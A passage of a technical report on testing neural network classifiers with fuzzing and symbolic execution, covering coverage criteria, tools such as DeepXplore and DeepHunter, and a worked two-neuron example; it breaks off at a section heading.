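# Fuzzing and Symbolic Execution for Testing Neural Networks: How the Tests Are Made and Whether They Reveal Real Bugs

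## Neural networks, test cases and the two methods in ordinary software

Fuzzing and symbolic execution are two ways of generating software test inputs automatically. Fuzzing runs a program on many altered copies of existing inputs and keeps those that cause new behavior or failures. Symbolic execution runs a program on variables instead of numbers, collects the conditions for following each path through the code, and passes them to a solver to find inputs that satisfy them. Both methods come from ordinary software testing, where symbolic execution dates from the mid-1970s. Since about 2017, researchers have also applied them to neural networks. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) collected 89 papers on just one branch of that work in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*.

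Tools of this kind, called test generators, can report failures in large numbers. *Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019), a survey of 144 papers, credits one early tool, DeepXplore, with revealing thousands of incorrect behaviours in driving systems. It is harder to tell whether any one of those is a real bug than it would be for a text editor, because of how a network acquires its behaviour.

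### What a trained network computes

To build a neural network that recognises cats, developers choose an architecture, supply examples, and run a training procedure to find the numbers that make the network work. Nobody writes down rules for recognising a cat the way a programmer writes the tax rules into a tax calculator.

The networks in the first part of this report are mostly classifiers, which assign each input one of a fixed set of labels. The input is an array of numbers, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and it passes through layers of artificial neurons. The *Certified Tester AI-Testing Syllabus* (2026), a course text from ISTQB, which certifies software testers, describes the calculation that every neuron performs. The neuron multiplies each value from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results, adds its own constant, called the bias, and applies a non-linear activation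 function to the sum. A common choice is ReLU, which turns negative values into zero and leaves others unchanged. The last layer produces one score per label, and the classifier returns the label with the highest score.

Training sets the weights and biases, which start as small random values. The training program repeatedly runs labeled examples through the network, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and adjusts the weights and biases to shrink the difference. Developers usually then freeze these values, so the deployed network is a fixed formula that may contain billions of numbers.

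A network small enough to work out by hand will serve as the running example. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, two neurons, and one score:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
- score = h1 − h2

The label is A if the score is positive and B otherwise, so the network needs only one score for the two labels. The first neuron has weights 1 and −1 and no bias; the second has weights 1 and 1 and a bias of −1.

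For the input (0.8, 0.3), the first neuron gives 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 and the second gives 0.8 + 0.3 − 1 = 0.1. The score is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, so the label is A. If the two inputs are swapped, the first neuron's sum becomes −0.5, which ReLU turns into zero. The second neuron still gives 0.1, so the score is −0.1 and the label is B.

### Test cases, oracles, failures and faults

*Software Testing for Machine Learning* (2022) describes a test case as a specific input paired with an expected output. The oracle is whatever decides whether the actual output is right or wrong. For a program that sorts a list of numbers, the oracle can be a few lines of code that check that the output contains the same numbers as the input and that none is smaller than the one before it. Testers can also compare the program's output with that of a second program built to do the same thing, or with that of an earlier version,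 though comparison with an earlier version is unlikely to reveal faults that version already contained.

The standard definitions of failure and fault come from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers deviates from correct service, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of that deviation inside the system. Under these definitions, a system can fail either by departing from its specification or by following a specification that did not properly describe what the system was for.

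ISTQB's general course, *CTFL Syllabus v4.0.1* (2024), notes that some faults cause a failure every time the code runs, some only in particular circumstances, and some never. A single wrong line can also cause a million failures, so the number of failures is not the number of faults. Testing can show that faults are present, but a test run with no failures does not prove that the code has no faults.

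### Fuzzing a short program

Baldoni, Coppa and colleagues (2016), in *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques*, explain their subject with a function of two whole numbers, a and b, which comes to this:

```
x = 1
y = 0
if a is not 0:
    y = x + 3
    if b is 0:
        x = 2 * (a + b)
assert that x - y is not 0
```

The last line is a check the programmer wrote, which stops the program with an error if x and y are equal. The task is to find inputs that trigger the error.

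Guessing is not a practical way to find the error. Each input can take 2³² values, so there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ pairs, and exactly one triggers the error, leaving aside numbers so large that they overflow. At a million guesses a second, trying every pair would take about 585,000 years.

A fuzzer does better because it builds on what it has already found. *On Interaction Effects in Greybox Fuzzing* (Kitsios, Böhme and Bacchelli, 2025) describes the usual loop. The fuzzer picks a seed, meaning an existing input, from a collection that people usually supply at the start. It makes from 16 to many thousands of mutated copies, runs the program on each, and records which parts of the code the run reached. It saves any copy that crashes the program for a person to look at. It adds any copy that reaches new code to the seeds, and later rounds mutate it further. The mutations are crude. AFL++, one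 of the most widely used fuzzers, has 32, such as flipping a random bit, adding a number from 1 to 35 to a byte, or deleting a block. In its main stage, it applies between 2 and 16 in a row.

If the fuzzing loop starts on the short program with the seed (1, 1), the first run sets y to 4, skips the inner line and passes the check, since 1 − 4 is −3. Eventually a mutation flips the lowest bit of b, which gives (1, 0). The check still passes, but this run is the first to reach the inner line, so the fuzzer keeps (1, 0) as a seed. It then only has to add 1 to a to get (2, 0), which makes x and y both 4, so the check fails and the program stops.

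Without the record of code reached, the fuzzer would have discarded (1, 0) like any other input that did not crash. Blackbox fuzzing has this limitation because, as *Multi-target Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing* (2026) explains, it observes only crashes.

### Symbolic execution of the same program

Symbolic execution finds (2, 0) without relying on chance. The engine treats a and b as unknowns and keeps two records as it steps through the code. The first is the current value of each variable, written in terms of a and b. The second is the path condition, the set of conditions an input must meet to follow the path taken so far. An assignment updates the first record. At an if-statement, the engine splits into two copies. One adds the condition to its path condition, the other adds the opposite, and both continue.

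The short program has three paths:

| Path condition | x | y | x − y at the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| a ≠ 0 and b ≠ 0 | 1 | 4 | −3 |
| a ≠ 0 and b = 0 | 2(a + b) | 4 | 2(a + b) − 4 |

On the first two paths the difference is a fixed number other than zero, so the check cannot fail there. On the third it can. The engine adds the failure itself to the path condition and asks a solver for numbers that satisfy the whole:

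a ≠ 0 and b = 0 and 2(a + b) − 4 = 0

The solver returns a = 2, b = 0. The three paths together cover every possible input, so the engine has also proved that nothing else breaks the program, which no amount of fuzzing could do.

This kind of completeness is not possible for larger programs. Every if-statement can double the number of paths, so 40 in a row can produce about a trillion. Solvers also have trouble with some kinds of arithmetic, and real programs call library code that the engine cannot analyze. The usual compromise is concolic execution, which combines concrete and symbolic execution. The engine runs the program on an actual input, say (1, 1), and records the path condition, a ≠ 0 and b ≠ 0. It then reverses the last condition and uses the solver to find an input that fits, which might be (1, 0). It runs the program on that input and repeats the process. Running the program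 determines the outcome of branches that the solver would otherwise have had to work out. But the engine may miss paths, and an input meant for one path may follow another. Baldoni and colleagues cite a measured rate of such divergences above 60%.

Symbolic execution has still been worth the effort. Baldoni and colleagues report that Microsoft has run symbolic tools around the clock since 2008, and that during the development of Windows 7 these tools revealed nearly 30% of the bugs found by file fuzzing, which other methods had missed. Researchers are still working on how to choose paths. In *Hybrid Concolic Testing with Large Language Models for Guided Path Exploration*, Eslamimehr (2026) uses a language model to read the source code and rank which paths to try next.

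### Why a crash settles the matter

Both methods produce inputs without using any knowledge of what the program is for, so they rely on an oracle to tell whether an input has exposed a bug. In the short program, the oracle was the check the programmer wrote. Where there is no such check, a crash can serve instead. According to *Classifying the Correctness of Generated White-Box Tests* (2017), a segmentation fault, which happens when a program tries to use memory it has no right to, is always the sign of a robustness fault. A tester can recognize it as a bug without a specification of the program.

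Nonsense inputs do little harm either. Fuzzers of this type mutate bits, as *Smart Greybox Fuzzing* (2018) describes, and flipping bits in an image file often makes it invalid. A sound program rejects the file with an error message, and the fuzzer loses only a fraction of a second. If the program crashes instead, the fault is worth fixing, because anyone can send the program an invalid file. But an internal function may crash on values that the rest of the program never passes to it, which is one reason Kitsios and colleagues call a crashing input only a potential bug until a person has looked at it.

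The method misses faults that do not cause a crash, such as a sorting program returning its list in the wrong order. Zhao, Tanveer and Zdravkovic (2026), in *Fail-Aware and Explainable Test Oracle Prediction*, call these silent faults the main gap in fuzzing, and their attempt to fill it shows how hard this is even for ordinary code. They trained a model to predict whether a test should pass or fail. It caught 23% of the failing tests in projects it had not seen in training. The previous model of this type caught only 3% but still had an overall accuracy of almost 87%, because most of the tests were passes.

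### What changes with a network

The example network runs the same lines of code on (0.8, 0.3) as on (0.3, 0.8). The labels differ because the numbers differ. Only ReLU contains anything like an if-statement. A single input can therefore run nearly all the code, after which a fuzzer that keeps only inputs that reach new code has nothing left to keep. Researchers have had to find substitutes for code coverage and program paths. For fuzzing, they use measures such as neuron coverage, the share of neurons that the tests have driven above some threshold. For symbolic execution, they replace paths with activation patterns, which record which neurons are on and which are off.

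The oracle is a worse problem. People train a classifier because they cannot write down the rule for telling cats from dogs, so they cannot write a specification to test against either. A person can label each picture, but Guo and colleagues point out that good labels are costly and slow to gather, and a test generator may produce thousands of pictures. A network that mistakes a cat for a dog returns "dog" without crashing, and fuzzers of ordinary programs overlook silent failures of this kind.

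A network also computes an output for any array of the right shape. Suppose that x1 and x2 in the example are measurements that always lie between 0 and 1. The input (500, −12) is then meaningless, but the network still computes h1 = 512, h2 = 487 and a score of 25, and assigns the label A. That score is more than sixty times the score of the sensible input (0.8, 0.3). Similarly, an image classifier will assign a label to television static. Developers can put a filter in front of the network, but then somebody has to define what a meaningful picture is, which is about as hard as the original task.

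A sorting program should sort every list correctly, but a classifier that labels 98% of photographs correctly may be very good, even though it gets 200 out of 10,000 wrong before any test generator is used. ISTQB concludes that a single error, such as classifying a cat as a dog, cannot reflect how well the model works overall. *A Software Engineering Perspective on Engineering Machine Learning Systems* (2020) argues that one or a few incorrect results do not necessarily mean there is a bug. Researchers disagree about how to use the word "bug" for a trained model, and *Hazards in Deep Learning Testing* (2023) rejects finding bugs as the sole aim of testing one.

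Zhang and colleagues say a fault may be in the data, the training program, or the framework, which is the library that carries out the calculations. A classifier with correct code may still fail to recognize cats in snow because its training examples included none.

In the running example, mutating the seed (0.8, 0.3) to (0.8, 0.6) makes h1 0.2, h2 0.4 and the score −0.2, which changes the label from A to B. This change could be a failure, or it could be correct if an input with a larger x2 really belongs to B. The three formulas aren't enough to tell which, because a tester also needs to know what x1 and x2 measure.

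## Fuzzing a neural network

A fuzzer for a neural network runs much the same cycle as one for an ordinary program, with two differences. It looks for new behavior in the neurons instead of the lines of code, and it reports a failure when the output breaks a rule about the label instead of when the program crashes.

### The loop, step by step

Zhang and Sui (2026), in *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks*, set out the standard loop before proposing a faster one. The tester supplies a network, a seed and a specification. The specification gives an allowed range for every number in the input and a property that the output must have throughout that range, usually that the label stays the same. The loop then runs as follows:

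1. Put the seed in a pool and give it a starting weight, its energy. Mark every neuron as uncovered and start an empty list of failures.
2. Draw an input from the pool. An input with twice the energy is twice as likely to come up.
3. Choose a direction and move the input one step that way.
4. If any value has left its allowed range, pull it back to the nearest limit.
5. Run the network and record its scores and the output of every neuron.
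6. Mark as covered any neuron whose output has passed the threshold for the first time.
7. Check the output property. If it does not hold, add the input to the list of failures.
8. If the input covered a new neuron or caused a failure, put it in the pool. Otherwise discard it.
9. Go back to step 2 until time runs out.

In the experiments, an input receives 10 units of energy if it adds new coverage and 100 if it causes a failure, so the loop spends much of its time testing inputs close to failures it has already found.

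The direction in step 3 can be random, or it can follow the gradient, which shows how a small increase in each input value would change the network's scores. Training uses the same kind of calculation to adjust the weights, but a fuzzer keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input. Zhang and Sui's own tool uses the gradient half the time and otherwise adds random noise or pushes values towards the ends of their ranges.

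Suppose the specification for the running example lets x1 vary from 0.75 to 0.95 and x2 from 0 to 0.6, and requires the label A. When both neurons are on, x1 cancels out and the score is 1 − 2·x2, so the label changes to B once x2 reaches 0.5. For example, at (0.8, 0.51), h1 is 0.29, h2 is 0.31 and the score is −0.02. Starting from (0.8, 0.3), the fuzzer has to raise x2 by about 0.2 to change the label.

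Neuron coverage doesn't help the loop here, because the seed already switches on both neurons and coverage is 100% before the loop has found any failure. A mutation to (0.8, 0.45) cuts the score from 0.4 to 0.1, three quarters of the way to a label change, but it switches on no new neurons, so the loop discards it. If each mutation moves x2 by at most 0.01, the loop will never reach x2 = 0.5, because it keeps no mutated copies after the first and so can't accumulate small changes. In the short program of the previous section, by contrast, the fuzzer kept (1, 0) because it reached a new line, and then needed only one more change to trigger the error.

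The gradient helps because it is 0 for x1 and −2 for x2, so a fuzzer that follows it downhill raises x2 and leaves x1 alone. The fuzzer still needs to take a large enough step, or several steps before checking whether to keep the result.

### Measuring what the tests have exercised

Neuron coverage comes from *DeepXplore* (2017). For a set of tests T and a network with neurons N, it is

NC(T) = (number of neurons whose output exceeds t for at least one test in T) / |N|

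where t is the threshold and |N| is the number of neurons. The case for it rested partly on a comparison with code coverage. Ten randomly chosen inputs were enough to run 100% of the code of each of 15 networks, but they never covered more than 34% of the neurons at a threshold of 0.75, with each layer's outputs rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

The threshold affects which mutations the loop keeps. With a threshold of 0.2 instead of 0, the seed in the running example no longer covers the second neuron, whose output is 0.1. The mutation to (0.8, 0.45) raises that output to 0.25, so the loop would now keep it. The mutation to (0.95, 0.3) also raises the output to 0.25, but it leaves the score at 0.4.

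Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, replaced the single threshold with a range. They ran the training data through the network and noted the lowest and highest output of each neuron. Their k-multisection coverage divides that range into k equal sections and counts how many the tests reach:

KMNC(T, k) = (sections reached, added up over all neurons) / (k × |N|)

Boundary coverage counts the neurons that the tests drive outside the range, above or below:

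NBC(T) = (neurons driven above their range + neurons driven below it) / (2 × |N|)

A variant, strong neuron activation coverage, counts only the neurons driven above their range and divides by |N|.

Ordinary test data leaves many neuron values untested. On LeNet-4, a small network for recognizing handwritten digits, the standard 10,000 test images reached 39.7% of the sections with k set to 10,000, and boundary coverage was 9.1%. When Ma and colleagues added 10,000 images altered to fool the network, the figures rose to 52.3% and 16.2%. They took such increases as a sign that tests with higher coverage are more likely to find defects. But the added images doubled the size of the test set, and another 10,000 ordinary images would probably have raised coverage too.

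Another approach compares each input with the training data directly. *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* (2018) introduced a measure of surprise based on the activation trace, the list of outputs that an input produces in a chosen set of neurons. The distance-based version is

surprise(x) = d(x, a) / d(a, b)

Here d is the distance between two traces, and a is the training input from the class the network assigns to x whose trace is closest to that of x. The training input from any other class whose trace is closest to that of a is b. A high value means x is far from familiar examples of its class, relative to the gap between classes. *Input Prioritization for Testing Neural Networks* (2019) explains the other version, which fits a probability density to the training traces and counts an input as surprising if its trace falls where the density is low.

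To turn surprise into a coverage criterion, testers divide the range of surprise values, up to some limit, into intervals and count how many the tests reach. Zhang and colleagues summarize a good test input as "sufficiently but not overly surprising". The measure is slow to compute because the number of distance calculations grows quadratically. Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021), in *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, cut the running time by up to 97% with a more efficient program.

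In the running example, the same inputs score differently under these criteria. Suppose the training set has four inputs: (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.2), labeled A, and (0.6, 0.7) and (1, 1), labeled B. Each neuron then ranges from 0 to 1 on the training data, and k = 5 divides that range into five sections of width 0.2. The table shows what each input would add to the seed's coverage.

| Input | Score | Label | Neurons newly on | New sections | Neurons above training range | Surprise |
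|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.3), the seed | 0.4 | A | – | – | – | 0.27 |
| (0.95, 0.3) | 0.4 | A | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.22 |
| (0.8, 0.45) | 0.1 | A | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.52 |
| (0.8, 0.51) | −0.02 | B | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.40 |
| (500, −12) | 25 | A | 0 | 0 | 2 | 676 |

The k-multisection criterion gives the fuzzer some guidance, but it rewards the useless move to (0.95, 0.3) as much as the useful one to (0.8, 0.45). Boundary coverage rewards only the meaningless input (500, −12), which the limits in the specification would have ruled out. Surprise distinguishes the two moves, at least with these four training inputs, but it gives the meaningless input by far the highest value, so the scale needs an upper limit.

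The criteria can also conflict. For a given input, a neuron's output falls either inside its training range, where it can add to k-multisection coverage, or outside it, where it can add to boundary coverage, so the neuron cannot add to both. In *Many-Objective Search-Based Coverage-Guided Automatic Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, Li, Wong and colleagues (2024) therefore treat the criteria as competing goals and search for sets of mutations that balance them. All of this work is based on the assumption, described in a survey by Guo and colleagues, that exploring more of a model's behavior makes errors more likely to turn up. Researchers dispute that assumption.

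### Four places to make the change

The simplest way to mutate an image is to change its pixels. Pixel values are numbers, so a fuzzer can follow the gradient to find tiny changes that alter the label. The result is usually the original picture with a faint layer of noise. Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2024) question the value of such tests in *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike*, since carefully constructed noise is unlikely to occur in practice.

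A fuzzer can instead transform the whole image by blurring it, rotating it or changing its brightness. DeepTest, an early tool for driving systems, used effects such as rain and fog to imitate real driving conditions. Each transformation has only a few settings, so the search is much smaller than searching over every pixel. The results are also easier to interpret, because a developer can do more with a failure in fog than with one caused by a pattern of noise. But the transformed image still shows the same objects in the same scene as the original.

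To get new content, some tools use a generative model, which is trained to produce images. SINVAD, a tool by Kang and colleagues, uses a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks trained together. The encoder compresses an image into a shorter list of numbers, called its latent vector, and the decoder turns such a list back into an image. For handwritten digits of 784 pixels, the latent vector has 400 numbers. SINVAD can add a random amount to one of these numbers and decode the result, which usually still looks like a digit because the decoder was trained to produce digits. Averaging the latent vectors of a 3 and an 8 and decoding the result tends to give a single digit with an intermediate shape, whereas averaging their pixels lays one faint digit over the other.

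SINVAD looks for possible failures by rejecting every image that keeps the seed's label and preferring, among the rest, those whose latent vectors are closest to the seed's. The search leads to images near the border between two classes, such as a digit that could be a 7 or a 9. In a survey, people found these images more confusing than images made by changing pixels. This supports the claim that SINVAD changes what a picture shows, but it creates a problem for the oracle, because it is hard to call a network's answer wrong when people cannot identify the digit either.

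Later tools choose their direction in the latent space more systematically. LATTE, from *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026), moves from the seed in ordered steps towards points that belong to other classes. In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026) compared two ways of controlling the latent vectors of another type of image generator. One mixed latent vectors and used binary search to find where the label changed, and the other limited the vectors at random. On three image datasets, mixing exposed more faults and produced images that were more varied and more often valid.

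A fuzzer can also push a latent vector out of the region where its decoder works well. Diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image over many small steps, are designed for noise that follows a normal distribution. A fuzzer that keeps adding changes to the noise distorts that distribution. In *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026), a statistical test detected the distortion within the first 5% of the search in most set-ups. A generator is also limited by its training data. If it was trained on the same pictures as the classifier, and none of them showed cats in snow, it is unlikely to produce such images.

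*Semantic Data Augmentation for Deep Learning Testing using Generative AI* (Missaoui, Gerasimou and Matragkas, 2023) puts a diffusion model inside a fuzzing loop. Its tool, GenFuzzer, finds the main object in a photograph, cuts it out, and has the model Stable Diffusion fill the gap from a text prompt. For example, a dog wearing sunglasses in the back of a car becomes a panda wearing sunglasses in the back of a car. The correct label changes with the picture, so the tester has to trust that the model drew a recognizable panda. An automatic filter discards low-quality images, but how many pass depends heavily on the quality measure. For one set of animal photographs, 92% of the images passed by one measure and 49% by another, which compared each image with its seed and so penalized the change the tool had made. The new images raised k-multisection coverage from 2.6% to 16.7% on those photographs,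 although random noise reached 14.6%. The evaluation measured coverage and image quality but did not count failures.

The last option is to describe the input by its structure and change the description. Riccio and Tonella model images with Bézier curves, smooth lines defined by a few control points. Moving a control point bends a pen stroke without adding stray pixels, and a tester can see exactly what changed. But Kang and colleagues argue that somebody has to write the model by hand, which is feasible for digits and very hard for a collection of photographs with a thousand kinds of object. The method is easier to use when the input already has an explicit structure. When DeepXplore tested classifiers that detect malicious Android apps, it could add entries to the file in which an app declares its permissions and components, but could not remove any, so that the app would keep working.

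### DeepXplore: making networks disagree

*DeepXplore* dealt with the missing oracle by testing several networks at once. Its developers took three networks trained for the same task and started from a seed that all three put in the same class, c. The tool then picked one network, j, to push away from that class, and one neuron, n, that no test had yet switched on. It followed the gradient to increase

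(sum of F_k(x)[c] over the other networks k) − λ₁ · F_j(x)[c] + λ₂ · f_n(x)

F_k(x)[c] is the confidence of network k that the input x belongs to class c, and f_n(x) is the output of neuron n. The sum keeps the other networks on the original class, the λ₁ term moves network j away from that class, and the λ₂ term rewards activating the new neuron. The two constants set how much their terms count relative to the sum. The tool repeated the step until the networks gave different labels.

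A disagreement shows that at least one of the networks is wrong, provided the picture has one correct label. Comparing the networks' outputs reveals the error without a human label, but a person has to look at the picture to tell which network made the mistake. The comparison misses any mistake that all three networks share.

To keep the pictures realistic, the developers let the tool change them in only three ways, by brightening or darkening the whole image by the same amount, altering a single small rectangle, or adding small black patches that imitate dirt on a lens. From 2,000 seeds for each network, it found between 789 and 2,000 inputs on which the networks disagreed, including 2,000 for each of the three Android app classifiers.

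The developers also tested what the coverage term contributed. In three runs on handwritten digits, switching it on raised neuron coverage by just over one percentage point and reduced the number of disagreements by 10% to 14%. They considered this worthwhile because the inputs became 7% to 30% more diverse. But they measured diversity as the average distance in pixel values between each new image and its seed. The experiment allowed only lighting changes, so a larger distance mainly means that the tool brightened or darkened the picture more.

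### DeepHunter: limits on mutation and a choice of seeds

*DeepHunter* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2018) needs only one network. Its oracle is a metamorphic relation, a rule about what should happen to the output when the input changes in a known way. In this case, a slightly altered picture should keep the label of its seed. The rule works only if the alterations preserve the picture's meaning, so the tool limits them.

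DeepHunter has eight transformations. Four change pixel values (contrast, brightness, blur and noise) and four move pixels around (shifting, scaling, shearing and rotation). An image may go through a pixel-moving transformation only once, because several in a row tend to make it unrecognizable. The others may follow one another as long as the total change passes a test with two constants, α and β, both between 0 and 1:

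- If the share of pixels that differ is below α, they may take any value.
- Otherwise, no pixel may differ by β × 255 or more, where 255 is the largest possible pixel value.

After a rotation, the tool compares each new image with the rotated version instead of the original, because the original's pixels no longer line up. The rule is only a rough check that an image has kept its meaning. If α were 2%, the tool could change 15 pixels of a 784-pixel digit to any value, which might be enough to close the gap in a 5 and make it look like a 6.

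DeepHunter also chooses its seeds differently from the standard loop. The chance of picking a group of images starts at 1 and falls each time the tool uses the group, down to a fixed minimum. Within the group, the images that have changed least get the most mutations because they have the most room left to change. DeepHunter moves images that cause a failure to a separate list and never returns them to the pool, whereas Zhang and Sui's loop gives them the highest energy.

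The choice of seeds greatly affected how many errors the tool found. In *Coverage-guided Fuzzing for Feedforward Neural Networks*, Xie, Chen and colleagues ran the tool for 2,000 rounds on LeNet-4, using neuron coverage to decide which images to keep. Favoring seldom-used seeds produced 2,096 errors, and picking seeds uniformly at random produced 2,030. The seed-selection rules of TensorFuzz and DeepTest, two other early tools, favor the newest seeds and produced 680 and 677 errors. A run without coverage guidance produced 390.

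Neuron coverage was the most productive criterion in that experiment, but it failed on a larger network, ResNet-20. In the 2018 tests, DeepHunter found no errors on that network when guided by neuron coverage, and at least 6,000 with every other criterion. After 24 groups of images, no mutation covered a new neuron, so the tool stopped keeping mutated images. It could then only apply one transformation at a time to the images it already had, and one mild transformation was rarely enough to change the label. The running example showed the same difficulty, which here occurred in a network with 2,570 neurons. The result also suggests that coverage may help a fuzzer mainly by making it keep partly changed images and change them further.

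### Running many specifications at once

Graphics processors can run a network on many inputs at once in little more time than they take to run it on one. Zhang and Sui built their 2026 tool around this parallelism. It stacks all the specifications for a network into one large array, with a row for each seed and its allowed ranges. A layer before the network brings any out-of-range value back within its range, and a layer after the network checks every output property. The tool chooses seeds, mutates them, runs the network and updates the coverage record for the whole array at once.

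The tool also replaces the fixed step size with a fraction s of the allowed range, either averaged over all the values or calculated separately for each. In the running example, x1 has a range of width 0.2 and x2 one of width 0.6. With s = 0.1, separate steps are 0.02 for x1 and 0.06 for x2. Raising x2 from 0.3 to 0.5 then takes four steps, compared with about 20 at the usual fixed size of 0.01. The fraction also grows each time the tool returns to the same seed, from 10% to 19% and then 27%. This gives the fuzzer another way to get past a point where it has stopped finding new coverage.

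Zhang and Sui tested six networks with over 400 specifications and compared the tool with a version that handles one input at a time. The table gives their results by step size.

| Images | Networks | Inputs per second, one at a time | Inputs per second, batched | Reported failures, one at a time | Reported failures, batched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 3 | 79.6 | 417.9 | 19,229 | 75,208 |
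| CIFAR100 | 2 | 15.2 | 524.0 | 14,562 | 61,527 |
| TinyImageNet | 1 | 10.9 | 430.7 | 16,890 | 25,274 |

The headline figures are up to 40 times the throughput and about 4 times as many failures, but these gains come from different sets of images. On TinyImageNet, throughput rose 40-fold but the number of failures found rose only 1.5-fold. On traffic signs, throughput rose 5-fold and failures nearly 4-fold, though the lead shrank from about 63,600 failures after five minutes to 34,600 after an hour.

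Zhang and Sui wrote the baseline program themselves to represent the approach they attribute to DeepHunter. Most of the improvement over this baseline comes from batching. The original DeepHunter already ran its mutated images through the network in batches, so the gain over that tool would probably be smaller. Separate and averaged step sizes found similar numbers of failures at the default setting. On TinyImageNet, separate steps found 38% more failures than averaged steps with s = 0.05, but 16% fewer with s = 0.3.

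Coverage cannot explain the difference on traffic signs, because every version reached 100% neuron coverage there. The 75,208 failures came from fewer than 50 seed images, an average of more than 1,500 per seed. The tool removes exact duplicates, but it puts each failing image back in the pool with high energy, so many of the failures are probably slightly altered copies of one another.

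## Symbolic execution of a neural network

In the running example, a fuzzer that changes only x2 has to raise it from 0.3 to at least 0.5 to change the label, usually in small steps. Symbolic execution can find that threshold directly by solving an inequality. The method needs branches, which a network has once a programmer writes each ReLU as an if-statement.

### Activation patterns as paths

In that form, the running example is a short program:

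```
if x1 - x2 > 0:
    h1 = x1 - x2
else:
    h1 = 0
if x1 + x2 - 1 > 0:
    h2 = x1 + x2 - 1
else:
    h2 = 0
score = h1 - h2
```

In *Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks*, Gopinath, Wang and colleagues (2018) translated networks into programs like this one to analyze them with methods for ordinary software. Each if-statement belongs to one neuron, and the branch the program takes shows whether that neuron is on or off. A path through the program is therefore an activation pattern, and its path condition is a set of inequalities in the inputs.

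The running example has four patterns:

| First neuron | Second neuron | Path condition | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | x1 > x2 and x1 + x2 > 1 | 1 − 2·x2 | A if x2 < 0.5, otherwise B |
| on | off | x1 > x2 and x1 + x2 ≤ 1 | x1 − x2 | A |
| off | on | x1 ≤ x2 and x1 + x2 > 1 | 1 − x1 − x2 | B |
| off | off | x1 ≤ x2 and x1 + x2 ≤ 1 | 0 | B |

Within each row, the score is linear, meaning a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The pattern determines whether each ReLU passes its sum on unchanged or returns zero, and a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum, so the score is also linear in a network with many layers. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) also proves that the inputs sharing a pattern form a convex region, so a straight line between any two of them stays inside it. Solvers handle linear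 conditions on a convex region better than other kinds of problems.

### Solving for a label change

The seed (0.8, 0.3) switches on both neurons. To look for a label change, the tool takes the path condition from the first row of the table and adds the condition for label B:

x1 − x2 > 0 and x1 + x2 − 1 > 0 and 1 − 2·x2 ≤ 0

The last condition gives x2 ≥ 0.5. If x1 stays at 0.8, the first condition requires x2 < 0.8, so any value from 0.5 up to 0.8 works. The solver might return (0.8, 0.51), which has a score of −0.02 and the label B.

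If the tool instead keeps x2 at 0.3 and treats x1 as the unknown, the conditions have no solution, because the score is 0.4 whenever both neurons are on. Lowering x1 to 0.2 changes the label to B, but a search that stays within the seed's pattern misses this input because it switches both neurons off.

Concolic execution gets to other patterns by reversing one of the conditions. Reversing the second one gives

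x1 − x2 > 0 and x1 + x2 − 1 ≤ 0

and the solver might return (0.6, 0.3). This input has a new pattern but a score of 0.3, so its label is still A.

### Why tools follow one input at a time

A network with n ReLU neurons has up to 2ⁿ activation patterns. A network with 300 neurons, which is tiny by current standards, has up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

Many of these patterns are impossible because their conditions contradict one another. For a network with one layer of n neurons and d inputs, the typical number of patterns that can occur is

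C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i neurons out of n. With ten neurons and two inputs, this comes to 1 + 10 + 45 = 56, out of a conceivable 1,024. Hanin and Rolnick estimate that deeper networks with random weights also have at most about nᵈ / d! patterns on average, provided that n is much larger than d. In their experiments, training changed the number little.

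The estimate is encouraging for networks with two inputs but not for those that take images. For a network with 10,000 neurons and a 784-pixel image of a digit as input, it still exceeds 10¹²⁰⁰. If the network has fewer neurons than inputs, the limit is 2ⁿ again.

Rangaya, Sng and Trinh (2024), in *Effective Search Space Pruning for Testing Deep Neural Networks*, discard many patterns at once by using unsatisfiable cores, which are small groups of conditions that contradict each other. Any pattern that contains such a group is impossible, so the tool can skip it without solving the rest of its conditions. They still describe the exponential number of combinations as the main challenge. Most test generators avoid this problem by starting from a concrete input and exploring only its pattern or neighboring ones.

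### A counterexample or a proof

A tester can check every pattern in a network as small as the running example. Suppose the tester wants to know whether the label can change when each seed input moves by at most 0.1. Then x1 lies between 0.7 and 0.9, and x2 between 0.2 and 0.4.

- The first neuron is off only if x1 ≤ x2. That cannot happen here, which rules out two of the four patterns.
- If both neurons are on, the score is 1 − 2·x2, which is at least 0.2.
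- If only the first is on, the score is x1 − x2, which is at least 0.3.

The score is positive in both patterns that can occur, so all the infinitely many inputs in this range get the label A. This proves that no label change exists in the range. The same argument works for any limit below 0.2. At 0.2, the range includes (0.8, 0.5), where the score is 0 and the label is B.

An input that breaks the required property is called a counterexample. A tool can find one by searching a single pattern, and anyone can check it by running the network. Proving that no counterexample exists requires covering every pattern that inputs in the range can produce. Formal verification aims either to find a counterexample or to prove that there is none, whereas a test generator only looks for counterexamples. In the range above, a search of the seed's own pattern finds nothing, but that does not rule out a label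 change with the second neuron off.

Even a proof shows only that the label stays the same throughout the range, not that A is the correct label anywhere in it.

### DeepCheck: one or two unknown pixels

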